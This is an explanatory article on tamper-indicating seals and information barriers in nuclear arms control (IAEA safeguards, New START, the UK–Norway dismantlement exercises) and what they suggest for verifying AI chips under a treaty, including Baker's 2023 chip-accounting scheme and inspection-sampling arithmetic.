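# Tamper-indicating seals in nuclear arms control and their lessons for verifying AI chips

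## How seals work and how the IAEA uses them

A tamper-indicating seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, door or machine since the seal was attached. Unlike a lock, it does not keep people out. Anyone with wire cutters can remove a seal, but it is hard to put everything back without anyone noticing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks more than twenty thousand seals a year as part of its safeguards, the inspections it uses to verify that states keep nuclear material out of weapons.

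An intact seal lets an inspector rely on an earlier count of nuclear material instead of repeating it. Suppose an inspector visits a store, counts the casks, measures some of them and finds that the totals agree with what the state has declared. The next visit may be three years away, and the count will still hold only if nobody has been inside the casks. Counting everything again each time would take a great deal of labour and expose people to radiation. The IAEA calls what the seal preserves between visits "continuity of knowledge".

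Since 2023, writers on AI governance have asked whether the same methods could work on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI models. States that agreed to limit the most powerful AI would each want proof that the others were complying, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work, so an agreement might also need checks on what the chips run.

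The *host* is the state or company under inspection, and the *inspector* is the party checking its claims. Papers on AI call them the Prover and the Verifier. A *tag* identifies one particular item and is hard to copy. The inspector can add a tag or use a natural feature of the item. The simplest tags are serial numbers and bar codes, according to *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page from NTI, a non-profit in Washington. A seal needs its own tag so that the inspector can tell it from a replacement of the same make.

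A seal protects only a container's opening, so it stays intact if somebody drills through the side. To detect that, inspectors use an *enclosure*, a container whose whole surface should reveal an intrusion. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several types, including boxes made of anodised aluminium, whose surface layer shows any cut, and boxes with optical fibres running through the walls. According to the survey, inspectors can design their own boxes freely, but a host might not allow coatings or alterations on its equipment. The inspector then has to measure the unmodified box, for instance by recording how its metal responds to an electromagnetic probe and looking for changes on the next visit.

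*Chain of custody* is the unbroken record that an item is the same one, unaltered, from one check to the next. Inspectors of nuclear warheads need it too, but they may not look at the item. They must instead use an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and releases only an agreed answer.

### One metal seal, there and back

The IAEA's standard seal since the 1960s has been a metal button three-quarters of an inch across. The anthropologist Anna Weichselbraun, who interned in the agency's safeguards department, describes how it is made and used in *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*. The seal has two halves, a brass-coloured disk and a copper-coloured cap that snaps over it. The manufacturer, in the United States, stamps the agency's initials and a six-digit number on the cap. Anyone with a stamp could copy the number, so technicians at an IAEA laboratory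 south of Vienna drop hot solder inside the cap and scratch it with a metal tool as it sets, and these scratches serve as the tag. Other technicians at headquarters photograph both halves and file the pictures under the seal's number. Five hundred seals arrive each week in a suitcase, and registering them usually takes three days.

In the field, the inspector threads a wire around an object such as the handle of a vault door, passes it through two holes in the disk, and ties it with three square knots. The inspector then trims the ends, snaps the cap over the knot, spins the cap to check that it sits properly, and writes down the seal's number and location. This is much harder in gloves and a hard hat inside a hot power station than at a desk in Vienna, so the agency trains new inspectors to tie the knot and has an error code for tying it badly. The seal then stays in place for up to three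 years.

The returning inspector first examines the wire and the door, then cuts the wire, fits a fresh seal and carries the old one back to headquarters. Technicians there decontaminate it, cut it open, photograph the scratches again and compare them with the picture on file. They also examine the knot. If everything matches, the inspector can finish the report and write to the state that the inspection was satisfactory. One inspector told Weichselbraun that this happens "99.9 percent of the time".

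The response to a failed seal check depends on what was sealed. If it was a box of instruments left overnight, the inspector may just reset the instruments' databases on the next visit. If it was a large amount of nuclear material, the agency has lost its continuity of knowledge and has to send inspectors back urgently to recount the material. Most of the possible causes are mundane, such as a badly tied knot or a bump from passing equipment.

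All this handling is where the money goes. A metal seal costs up to $40, and only about $3 of that is material.

The procedure is also slow, for two reasons. First, someone might open the vault a week after the inspector leaves, and nobody would look at the seal until the next visit. Second, the agency cannot be sure that the seal it collected is the one it fitted until technicians in Vienna have cut it open. By then the inspector has left the site, and the host has had free use of it. Reading the seal on site removes the second delay, but only a seal that sends out a signal while the inspector is away can shorten the first.

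### Seals that an inspector can read on site

The IAEA has had on-site alternatives for years, and is now replacing the metal seal with one.

| Seal | What reveals tampering | What makes a copy hard | Where the inspector reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Damage to the wire, knot or cap | Hand-made scratches inside the cap | Vienna, after removal |
| Cobra | A change in the light pattern from a fibre-optic loop | The chance arrangement of cut fibres | On site, with a camera |
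| EOSS | A break in the light passing through optical fibres | Cryptographic authentication of the seal's data | On site, with an electronic reader |
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | Tamper-indicating features in the seal's parts | Unique patterns etched into the surfaces | On site, with a handheld reader |

Hymel (2014), in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, slides from the US Sandia National Laboratories, separates passive seals, which need no power, from active ones, which do. The Cobra seal is passive. Its loop is a bundle of optical fibres, and when the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks an arbitrary set of fibres. Light sent through the loop then forms a pattern unique to that seal, which the inspector photographs and compares on later visits. Cobra costs more than a wire loop and takes longer to install. Hymel reports that the IAEA used about 1,200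 Cobra seals a year, compared with 18,000 metal seals.

EOSS, the Electronic Optical Sealing System, is an active seal. Smartt and Gastelum note that optical fibres run through the walls of its body, so the housing itself works as a small enclosure. Hymel lists the parts of electronic seals in general as a microprocessor connected to the loop, a memory that stores events, and an authentication unit. The seal authenticates its data by marking it with a secret cryptographic key, so a counterfeit without the key cannot produce a record that the reader will accept. If the seal has a clock, its event log can show when somebody opened the vault, whereas a cut wire on a metal seal shows only that it happened at some point since the last visit. Some electronic seals also transmit their data, so an intrusion can be detected the same day rather than at the next inspection. Electronic seals cost more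 than metal ones and need batteries and maintenance.

According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a newer electronic seal has started to replace EOSS and was already in use at eight facilities in four states.

The bigger change concerns the metal seal. In 2020 the IAEA invited outsiders to propose a better one, ideally a seal that an inspector could verify without breaking it. In *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)*, Smartt recounts that the agency published about 40 requirements. In 2022 the IAEA announced the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, whose design came from a project inside the agency. The seal is coin-sized, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and needs no battery or tools. The IAEA etches unique structures and patterns into its parts, and a handheld reader checks them against reference photographs and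 logs who attached the seal, where and when. By August 2025 the new seal was still only "gradually" replacing the old one. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (2021), Enders, Baird and colleagues, all IAEA staff, had warned that it would be hard to replace a device so embedded in the agency's habits, and that cost, security and ease of use would conflict.

Security and ease of use do seem to conflict when inspectors check seals in the field instead of a laboratory. According to *Security Printing and Seals*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, the banknote industry thinks a forgery has almost no chance against the issuing bank's laboratory if the bank has done its job. Forgers have a better chance in the field, where a competent inspector has only equipment that is cheap and light enough to carry, and serious forgers will understand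 that equipment completely. Anderson is writing about banknotes and product labels, but much the same applies to a handheld seal reader. When the IAEA checks seals at the vault door instead of in Vienna, it works faster but examines them less thoroughly, unless it keeps taking a share of the new seals back for closer inspection.

A seal must also avoid false alarms, and a rival design from Sandia shows how hard that is. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a transparent disk filled with coloured beads that turn black on contact with air. Piercing the disk or pulling out the wire visibly ruins it, and the random arrangement of the beads makes each disk unique. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour when the Sandia team removed it from the airless box where they had built it, and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. The rest began to darken with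 age, and within three or four months at room temperature some were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. The IAEA had asked for a seal that would last up to three years at anything from −50 to +150 °C.

The latest figure is more than 24,000 seals verified in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which cites an agency video. The IAEA's totals were 23,600 for 2020 and 26,000 for 2023. These totals count checks on seals of every kind, including those on plant equipment and the agency's own instruments as well as on nuclear material. Hymel estimated that the agency fielded about 30,000 passive and 2,000 active seals a year around 2006, but that estimate counts seals fielded rather than checks, so the lower recent totals don't show a decline.

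### How far to trust an intact seal

IAEA technicians call the metal seal robust because, they say, nobody has yet defeated it, meaning opened it without leaving evidence. Roger Johnston, who ran tests of seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, replied that by definition "defeated seals are never detected" (quoted in Weichselbraun).

Johnston is right that the agency would see a clean record whether nobody had ever tried to defeat a seal or somebody had tried and succeeded. Finding out how strong a seal is requires a vulnerability assessment, in which friendly experts attack it and report what they find. Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos published a series of these assessments from the mid-1990s on. Anderson, who takes the definition of a seal from that team, writes that most seals are "still fairly easy to defeat". That judgement covers seals in general, including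 the ones on medicine bottles and branded goods, whereas the IAEA sets requirements that White and colleagues say no commercial seal meets. It therefore doesn't show that the metal cap seal is weak, but forty-odd years without a detected defeat are poor evidence that the seal is strong.

At an IAEA symposium in Vienna in 1997, Johnston and a colleague, Anthony Garcia, presented simple, low-cost ways to make tags and seals much more secure. Much of that security depends on procedure, which covers how an organisation buys, stores, records, fits and removes seals, and how it trains the people who do this. Specialists at Argonne National Laboratory, whom Weichselbraun also quotes, held that with a good protocol "a modest seal can provide excellent security", while a sophisticated one used carelessly may be worse than useless. By this standard the IAEA does rather well, since the photographs,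 the paired halves and the error codes for knots are all part of its procedure, as is most of that $40.

The IAEA does less well at replacing old designs. White and colleagues point out that the longer a type of seal stays in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness in it. Seal specialists normally retire a design after a limited number of years, but the metal seal has been in service for decades longer than that.

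The agency's defenders can answer that it never bases a conclusion on a seal alone. Where a seal protects a large amount of nuclear material, a camera usually covers the same spot, and inspectors can check the footage or recount the material. The agency kept nearly 1,400 cameras running in 2025 and took nearly 1,000 samples. It also compares states' accounts with its own measurements, and it wants better randomised inspections so that hosts cannot plan around a known schedule. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* also argues for overlapping methods but adds that losing even one weakens the system in the long run.

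Cameras and recounts are a good backup when an inspector has reason to doubt a seal. But if someone has defeated the seal without leaving a trace, the IAEA's check in Vienna will find nothing wrong and no one will order a recount. Cameras and recounts then help only if inspectors use them on a schedule that doesn't depend on the seal results.

### Iran's broken seals

On 10 January 2006 Iran broke IAEA seals on centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Natanz and resumed enriching uranium. On 4 February the agency's Board of Governors referred the country to the UN Security Council. The seals did not expose any cheating in this case, because Iran broke them openly.

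Weichselbraun compares this with two earlier removals. In mid-2004 Iran took seals off research centrifuges, and the IAEA reported that its monitoring could not be considered effective without them. Few people noticed, and years later an Iranian diplomat who had taken part in the negotiations remembered only the removals of 2005 and 2006. In August 2005 Iran announced by letter that it would restart uranium conversion at Isfahan, asked the agency to arrange continued monitoring, and then cut the seals. Surveillance continued, and a spokeswoman said the agency had gone from monitoring a frozen facility to monitoring an active one. This time the board held an emergency meeting, and in September it found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement.

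Between the first removal and the second, Iran had reached the Paris Agreement with Britain, France and Germany, under which it suspended this work and voluntarily accepted seals to mark the suspension. Removing the seals the second time meant abandoning that agreement, which is why the outcry did not correspond to the loss of knowledge.

A broken seal means that the inspector can no longer rule out that somebody had access, but it does not show why the seal was broken. Iran maintained that its negotiating partners had broken their promises first and that it had a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The American envoy held up a copper seal at a press conference and spoke of a "dangerous course". A broken seal was consistent with both accounts. The evidence that mattered for judging intent was Iran's record on safeguards and the questions still outstanding, which the board cited in February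 2006 when it wrote of a "lack of confidence in Iran's intentions".

Inspectors in Iran have had difficulty getting to the seals since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of the material was missing, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the attacks, and Iran had not disclosed how much survived or where it was. Grossi hoped to be there soon, but in mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the bombed facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

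## Inspecting warheads without revealing their design

An IAEA inspector who doubts the seal on a cask of uranium can measure the uranium again. Inspectors can't freely measure a nuclear warhead, because detailed measurements would reveal its design. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) also forbids states that have nuclear weapons from helping others to build them, and forbids states that have none from accepting such help, so a Norwegian inspector must not learn a British design even if the British are willing to show it.

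### Counting missiles and covered warheads

For decades the United States and the Soviet Union avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers instead of the warheads themselves. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first treaties relied on satellites and other intelligence. From the late 1980s, each side also sent the other regular data on its missiles and let inspectors check a selection of it.

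On-site inspection began with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. American inspectors lived next to the missile factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and watched its exits, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked partly similar. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray scanner that imaged part of each missile through its canister. The images had to be detailed enough to tell the two types apart, and the Soviet side wanted them to reveal nothing more. In March 1990, several missiles left the plant unscanned while the two governments argued over how to operate the machine.

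New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. Each missile carried a serial number that inspectors could compare with the host's declared list. The inspectors picked a missile, and the host exposed its front end, with a soft cover over each warhead, so that the inspectors could count the objects underneath. If the host declared one of the objects non-nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. They brought the detector themselves, and the host had the right to examine it when they arrived.

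New START inspectors didn't need to confirm that each shape they counted was a real warhead. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, and every shape counted against that limit, so a host gained nothing by passing off a dummy as a warhead.

All of these inspections have since ended. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, after each side accused the other of breaking it and their joint commission failed to resolve the dispute. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, neither country had inspected the other's missiles for almost six years. In April, Mayhew and colleagues wrote that nothing had replaced the treaty.

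### How an information barrier works

A treaty on dismantling warheads would reverse the host's incentive. The host could hand over a dummy, let the inspectors confirm its destruction and keep the real warhead. Inspectors would therefore need to get evidence of what is in the container without seeing the measurements.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the agency check plutonium that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2010 history of such projects by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that the partners reviewed every available way of measuring plutonium. Each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so the partners put an information barrier between the data and the inspectors.

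The plutonium stays in its closed container. Detectors next to it record gamma rays, whose energies show which isotopes are present, and count neutrons, which help to show how much plutonium there is. The readings go into a closed electronic unit, which compares them with thresholds that both sides have agreed in advance. The Trilateral Initiative used three: the container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of the isotope plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be at most 0.1, as it is in weapons material, and the plutonium's mass had to exceed a minimum agreed for each facility. The unit then shows only "pass" or "fail". Components with isotope ratios of 0.05 and 0.08 both pass, and the inspector cannot tell them apart.

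A barrier can also compare an object with a template, the stored radiation signature of a known type of warhead. The Trilateral partners chose thresholds instead. They also decided not to check whether the plutonium had come from a warhead, because they thought the necessary measurements would put too many secrets at risk. A pass therefore showed that the box held a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that a weapon had been dismantled.

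The partners built and demonstrated a prototype. In September 2002 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told its member states that the methods could verify any form of fissile material without disclosing secrets. He overstated this, since the partners had not worked specifically on uranium, the other bomb material. However, they stopped for reasons other than technology.

The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms. It planned to submit whole warhead cores, but Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement but didn't get it. A separate US–Russian deal in 2000 on disposing of plutonium drew political attention away, and the new Bush and Putin administrations had other priorities. They closed the initiative in 2002, before it was settled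 how the IAEA could trust the equipment or what should happen if a container failed.

### Seals for the Mayak store

Russia was meanwhile building a store for weapons plutonium at Mayak, in the Urals, with American help, and the two countries discussed how to seal its contents. PNNL, a US government laboratory, tested eight types of seal for the store: the metal cap seal that the IAEA uses, a version of it with an electronic serial number, the fibre-optic Cobra seal and five adhesive labels. The tests included exposure to radiation, heat, cold, damp and vibration.

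PNNL planned to test 70 seals of each type. If a proportion *p* of all such seals is faulty, the chance that all 70 pass is (1 − *p*)^70, which falls to 10% when *p* is 3.2%. Seventy passes therefore give 90% confidence that fewer than 3.2% are faulty. Lowering the 3.2% to 1% would have required testing 230 seals of each type, which PNNL considered impractical.

The most useful finding came from a full-size mock-up of the lid that would cover each storage tube, and even thorough tests of the seals alone would not have revealed it. A metal cap seal fitted into the recess in the lid, but someone could quite possibly have lifted the lid and put it back without disturbing the seal. The Cobra seal didn't fit at all. PNNL proposed drilling two more holes in the lid and welding a small box to the tube.

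The tests were also one-sided, because PNNL had received little detail on what Russia required and no Russian seals to test. PNNL left a parallel study at Los Alamos to examine whether someone could defeat the seals. Russia would still have had to approve any seal. When experts from both countries listed their criteria in 1999, the American list began with vulnerability, while the Russian list began with compliance with Russian law, followed by the possibility of buying from a Russian manufacturer.

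### Britain and Norway rehearse an inspection

In 2007 Britain and Norway started the UK–Norway Initiative, the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to work together on verifying warhead dismantlement. They invented a treaty between two imaginary countries. Norway played the nuclear-weapon state and Britain played the inspector, so the hosts had no real warhead secrets to reveal.

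A British team visited a Norwegian nuclear site in December 2008 to negotiate access and returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantlement of one mock bomb over several days. Cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope, stood in for the plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), by Norway and the United Kingdom, gives a frank account of the visit.

The inspectors first swept the empty rooms with radiation detectors, then put seals on the inside and checked the people and equipment that went in or out. Because the host supplied the seals, the inspectors added their own tags. They mixed glitter into an adhesive, applied it to each seal and photographed the random pattern. To check a seal, they photographed it again, took the picture to an office outside the secure area and switched between the two images on a computer to see whether anything had changed.

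The host took the bomb apart in stages, out of the inspectors' sight, and used a different container at each stage. After each stage, the inspectors used an information barrier to check the container that supposedly held the core, and ordinary detectors to check that no radioactive material was leaving in any of the others.

Reistad, Burjan and colleagues had already concluded from the first visit that custody depended on both the seals and the measurements (*Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, 2009). A seal shows that nobody opened a container overnight, but the host has to open it the next morning to do the work, and a seal on the new container doesn't show what went into it. Inspectors can measure the new container to confirm that it holds cobalt, but the measurement doesn't show where that cobalt was the day before.

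The exercises ran into many problems. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, others were hard to photograph because of where they were placed, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts covered sensitive tools with shrouds, which could also have hidden a container for smuggling material out. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff and took measurements unsupervised, although the plan was for the host to take all measurements. According to Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation observed the exercises, an employee unaware of the exercise pulled on a sealed door. The inspectors had to rely on imaginary camera footage to explain the disturbed seals.

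The barrier showed a green light all four times the inspectors used it, but green meant only that cobalt was present. The inspectors could not confirm that the object was the bomb the host had declared. The partners call this the initialisation problem. If the host brings in a fake on the first day, seals and measurements will prove only that the same fake reached the store.

In December 2010 Britain took its turn as host, and Norway inspected an Atomic Weapons Establishment site. The planners told the British team to put security first and to react to requests rather than offer help. UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom*, the partners' report on the exercise, states that as a result only four inspectors at a time could enter the building, for at most 75 minutes, and changing into protective clothing took up much of that time. The hosts refused to describe how they had built the container,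 so the Norwegians could not judge how well a seal on it would work. The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

The joint information barrier took the United Kingdom and Norway longer to develop than they had hoped. They agreed on one design, and each country built a prototype from it to detect cobalt. In 2009 they expected to have an enhanced version that could determine an isotope ratio the following year. They tested the barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, but had to improve its accuracy before testing it again in 2014. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but their report *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes it as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

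### Equipment that both sides can trust

The host and the inspector each have reason to distrust an information barrier built by the other. The inspector's might contain a hidden transmitter that sends out the secret readings, and the host's might show a green light whatever is in the container.

*Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines the check that each side needs to make on the equipment. In *certification*, the host checks that the equipment reveals nothing sensitive. In *authentication*, the inspector checks that it works as specified and that nobody has altered it to falsify the result.

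These checks interfere with each other. The inspector would like to take the device apart after using it, but the host will not release it because its memory may by then hold secrets. The host must also worry about leaks that don't involve transmitters. Tolk gives the example of a device that reaches its answer quickly, which would suggest a strong radiation source.

The inspector cannot rely only on testing the device with known samples, because the device might contain what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", which makes it work properly in tests but give false results in real use. Tolk advises keeping the design simple, opening all the software to inspection and, where possible, buying parts anonymously so that an adversary cannot alter them before delivery.

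Britain and Norway assumed from the start that neither would trust a barrier it had not helped to design. They used standard commercial parts and simple computing because, even if experts could authenticate a complex device, they would struggle to convince politicians. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then take the original away to examine. After a measurement, they could still examine everything except the module that had processed the data. The two countries wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly to see which version was easier to authenticate.

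Random selection adds a check that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units and has rigged one. The inspector randomly picks one unit for use and five others to take apart in a laboratory. The rigged unit has a 10% chance of going into use and a 50% chance of being found in the laboratory. Rigging a second unit doesn't help the host. The chance that one rigged unit goes into use and the other is not taken apart is about 9%, while the chance that the laboratory finds at least one rises to about 78%. If the host has rigged all ten, the laboratory is certain to discover the rigging.

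The calculation assumes that taking a unit apart would reveal the rigging, which is hard to ensure when the unit contains a microprocessor. It also assumes that the unit in use is the one the inspector drew. In the 2010 exercise, the Norwegians drew two sets of seals at random. They took one set away for destructive analysis and left the other with the host in a clear plastic bag, which they were supposed to keep in view. Both sides lost sight of the seals at points before the host applied them. A dishonest host could have swapped them then, and analysis of the other set would not have revealed the swap.

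The Trilateral partners had arrived at a similar method. The two states might need 18 months to review equipment built by the IAEA, so the partners preferred to have the states build several copies themselves. The IAEA would then take away a sample to examine and seal the rest.

### Rehearsals without a treaty

Neither the Trilateral barrier nor the British–Norwegian one was ever used under a treaty in force. In *The Disarmament Laboratory*, Plant (2019) asks whether Britain's research contributes to disarmament or only to the diplomacy around it. Britain has cut its arsenal without letting anyone verify the cuts, and the only nuclear arms control agreement it has joined is the test-ban treaty. Plant thinks the research helped Labour governments placate opponents of nuclear weapons in their own party, though he doesn't think this was the whole motive.

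The exercises were also less adversarial than a real inspection might be. No one on the host's side tried to cheat in 2009, whereas an American field test in 1967 had included attempts at evasion. At a 2011 workshop summarised in the UK-Norway Initiative's *The UK*, delegates from other countries similarly said that real regimes might be more hostile. Reistad (2016) conceded in *Disarmament Verification* that researchers had explored only a limited number of approaches.

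Norway and the United Kingdom concede that methods developed without a particular treaty in mind may be hard to use under a real one, but argue that testing them in a specific scenario is an effective way to find the difficulties. They had deliberately made the 2010 exercise confrontational. The workshop delegates had doubts, but thought that exercises were a good way to find new problems and make a later failure less likely. This is convincing for procedures, since it took a rehearsal to discover that the seals would peel off the paint and that people would lose sight of the bag.

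The exercises are much weaker evidence that the methods would catch cheating. In 2009 both teams reported high confidence "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures, while in 2010, when the host was guarded, the inspectors' confidence was low. Their confidence seems to have depended a good deal on how helpful the host was. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the process.

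## Baker's 2023 plan for counting and inspecting AI chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, was probably the first close study of what drafters of an AI treaty could learn from nuclear verification. Baker, then at Stanford University, did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The study covers about a dozen verification methods, including satellites, seismic stations, spies and short-notice inspections. Baker mentions seals only briefly, among the IAEA's methods.

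### The argument

Baker considers treaties that would set rules for training large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Each chip would contain a mechanism that reveals violations, such as a tamper-evident log of the chip's activity. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and whether the mechanisms still worked as designed.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past negotiations show what states are likely to object to: the exposure of secrets, the direct costs, and the lack of precedents and legal authority.
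2. Nuclear agreements faced each of these objections in a similar or stronger form, and states adopted the agreements anyway and made them work.
3. Two preparations would reduce the objections to AI verification to that level. Researchers would have to develop private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware, and states would have to set up an early, incomplete verification system that they could extend later.
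4. With both preparations, therefore, the main foreseeable obstacles would be ones that nuclear arms control has managed.

There is good evidence for the second premise. Nearly all states tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Disclosing the locations of data centres seems a reasonable request by comparison. States have also accepted cameras and inspectors close to centrifuges whose designs are secret. The IAEA's legal authority grew in steps. Its safeguards at first covered only research reactors, and extending them to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities took most of the 1960s.

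The third premise is much harder to support, because the first preparation contains most of the unsolved technical problems. Baker acknowledges this in a footnote and calls the preparations "tall orders". Nuclear history suggests that states will let inspectors near their secrets if the inspection method doesn't reveal them, but it doesn't show whether anyone will find such a method for chips.

Baker never discusses the information barriers that researchers built for warheads, although they are the closest nuclear precedent for checking a secret object privately. The nearest thing in the study is the soft covers that hid warheads during New START inspections. An appendix states that nuclear arms control offers "no obvious analogues" to verification centred on hardware or software. This seems too strong, since Britain and Norway spent years working out how to trust electronics that the other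 side might have rigged. But information barriers wouldn't have helped Baker's argument much, because Baker counts a difficulty as manageable only if states adopted a system with the same difficulty and that system worked. No treaty in force has ever used an information barrier.

### Keeping account of every chip

Appendix G describes how inspectors could verify a state's account of its AI chips. Under a hypothetical treaty, the state gives each chip a unique identifier and declares where all its chips and chip-making machines are. Except for limited periods in transit, it may keep chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and facilities that destroy old chips.

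An ordinary serial number is too easy to copy, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends a secret cryptographic key inside the chip or a physical feature that nobody can clone. The outside of a chip proves little about the inside. For bunniestudios' *Name that Ware, March 2023* (2023), a hardware engineer dissolved the casings of memory cards labelled with the same brand and capacity, and found very different chips in them. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that adhesive glitter and a photograph might be enough if inspectors only need to recognise a chip on rare visits. British inspectors used this method on seals in Norway.

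Baker goes through the ways a host might cheat and matches each with methods of detection, most of them borrowed from nuclear inspections.

| What the host might do | How inspectors might detect it |
|---|---|
| Make more chips than it reports | Instruments on the production line, records of purchases, monitoring of factory exits |
| Build a secret chip factory | Satellites, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
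| Remove chips from a declared site | Random "diversion" inspections, cameras |
| Remove chips in transit | Cameras, "diversion" inspections at the destination |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction site |
| Run a secret data centre | Satellites, records of equipment purchases, inspections of suspicious sites |
| Hide extra chips in a declared data centre | Counts, searches of other rooms, checks of the building's layout |
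| Alter declared chips | Random "tampering" inspections, cameras |

In a diversion inspection, the inspectors pick identifiers at random from the declared list and the operator has to produce those chips. An operator could claim to have just shipped them elsewhere, so Baker suggests that sites hold chips for a minimum time before passing them on. The exit monitoring is modeled on that at the Votkinsk missile factory. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could help against every kind of cheating.

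Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. At least two methods cover each route to an undeclared site, at least two more cover each way of keeping or using chips there, and human sources add another layer. Baker counts three layers against tampering: inspections that check for it, cameras and human sources.

All three layers have weaknesses. A camera may show a technician opening a server, but this would be routine because, as Harack and colleagues point out, AI chips often fail and need attention. A whistleblower has to know about the tampering and be willing to report it. Only the tampering inspection involves examining the chip itself, and Baker doesn't explain how the inspector would recognise an altered one. The appendix doesn't propose putting seals on chips either.

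Baker presents the scheme as an illustration, "not a policy suggestion", to show that methods with successful nuclear precedents could in principle keep track of chips. The first step is a declared inventory. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates the feasibility of hardware inventories as low for now because no central body has the power to demand them. Baker's second preparation would create roughly such a body.

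### How many chips to check

Nobody could regularly inspect every AI chip in the world, but inspectors don't need to if the violation they are looking for takes thousands of chips. Baker adapts a formula from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs:

n = F · log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

*n* is the number of chips to check each year, and *F* is the number of rounds of checks per year. *N* is the total number of chips, *M* is the number that a serious violation would require, and *p* is the desired probability of catching at least one of those *M* chips. The reasoning is the same as in PNNL's plan for testing seals. The probability that none of *n* randomly chosen chips is part of the violation is (1 − M/N)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for *n* gives the formula for one round.

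Baker assumes a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, deliberately far more than existed. Even at $1,000 each, they would cost about as much as the world then spent on research and development in a year. Baker considers violations that use either 100,000 or 10,000 chips for a year. The smaller violation would use about ten times the computing time behind PaLM, a large Google model of 2022 that took around 6,000 chips two months to train. To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation with one round of inspections a year, inspectors would need to check 58,000 chips if the violation used 100,000, and 580,000 if it used 10,000.

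By comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year when it takes inventories, and about 25,000 seals. The higher figure for chips is three or four times the IAEA's workload.

With a more realistic number of chips, inspectors would need far fewer checks. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the number of AI chips in data centres was entering the range of millions to tens of millions. The same formula gives about 2,300 checks a year when *N* is 10 million and *M* is 10,000, though Baker did not calculate this case. A host would gain little by trying to finish faster. Doing a year's work in a month would take twelve times as many chips, so inspectors would have to come twelve times as often but could check a twelfth as many chips on each visit.

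The number of inspections depends heavily on how large a violation the treaty has to catch. Shavit also assumes 10 million chips, but wants to detect a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. About a hundred of the fast chips in this example could do that much work in a year. Inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 a year, so the job would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips, *M* falls and the number of checks rises in proportion.

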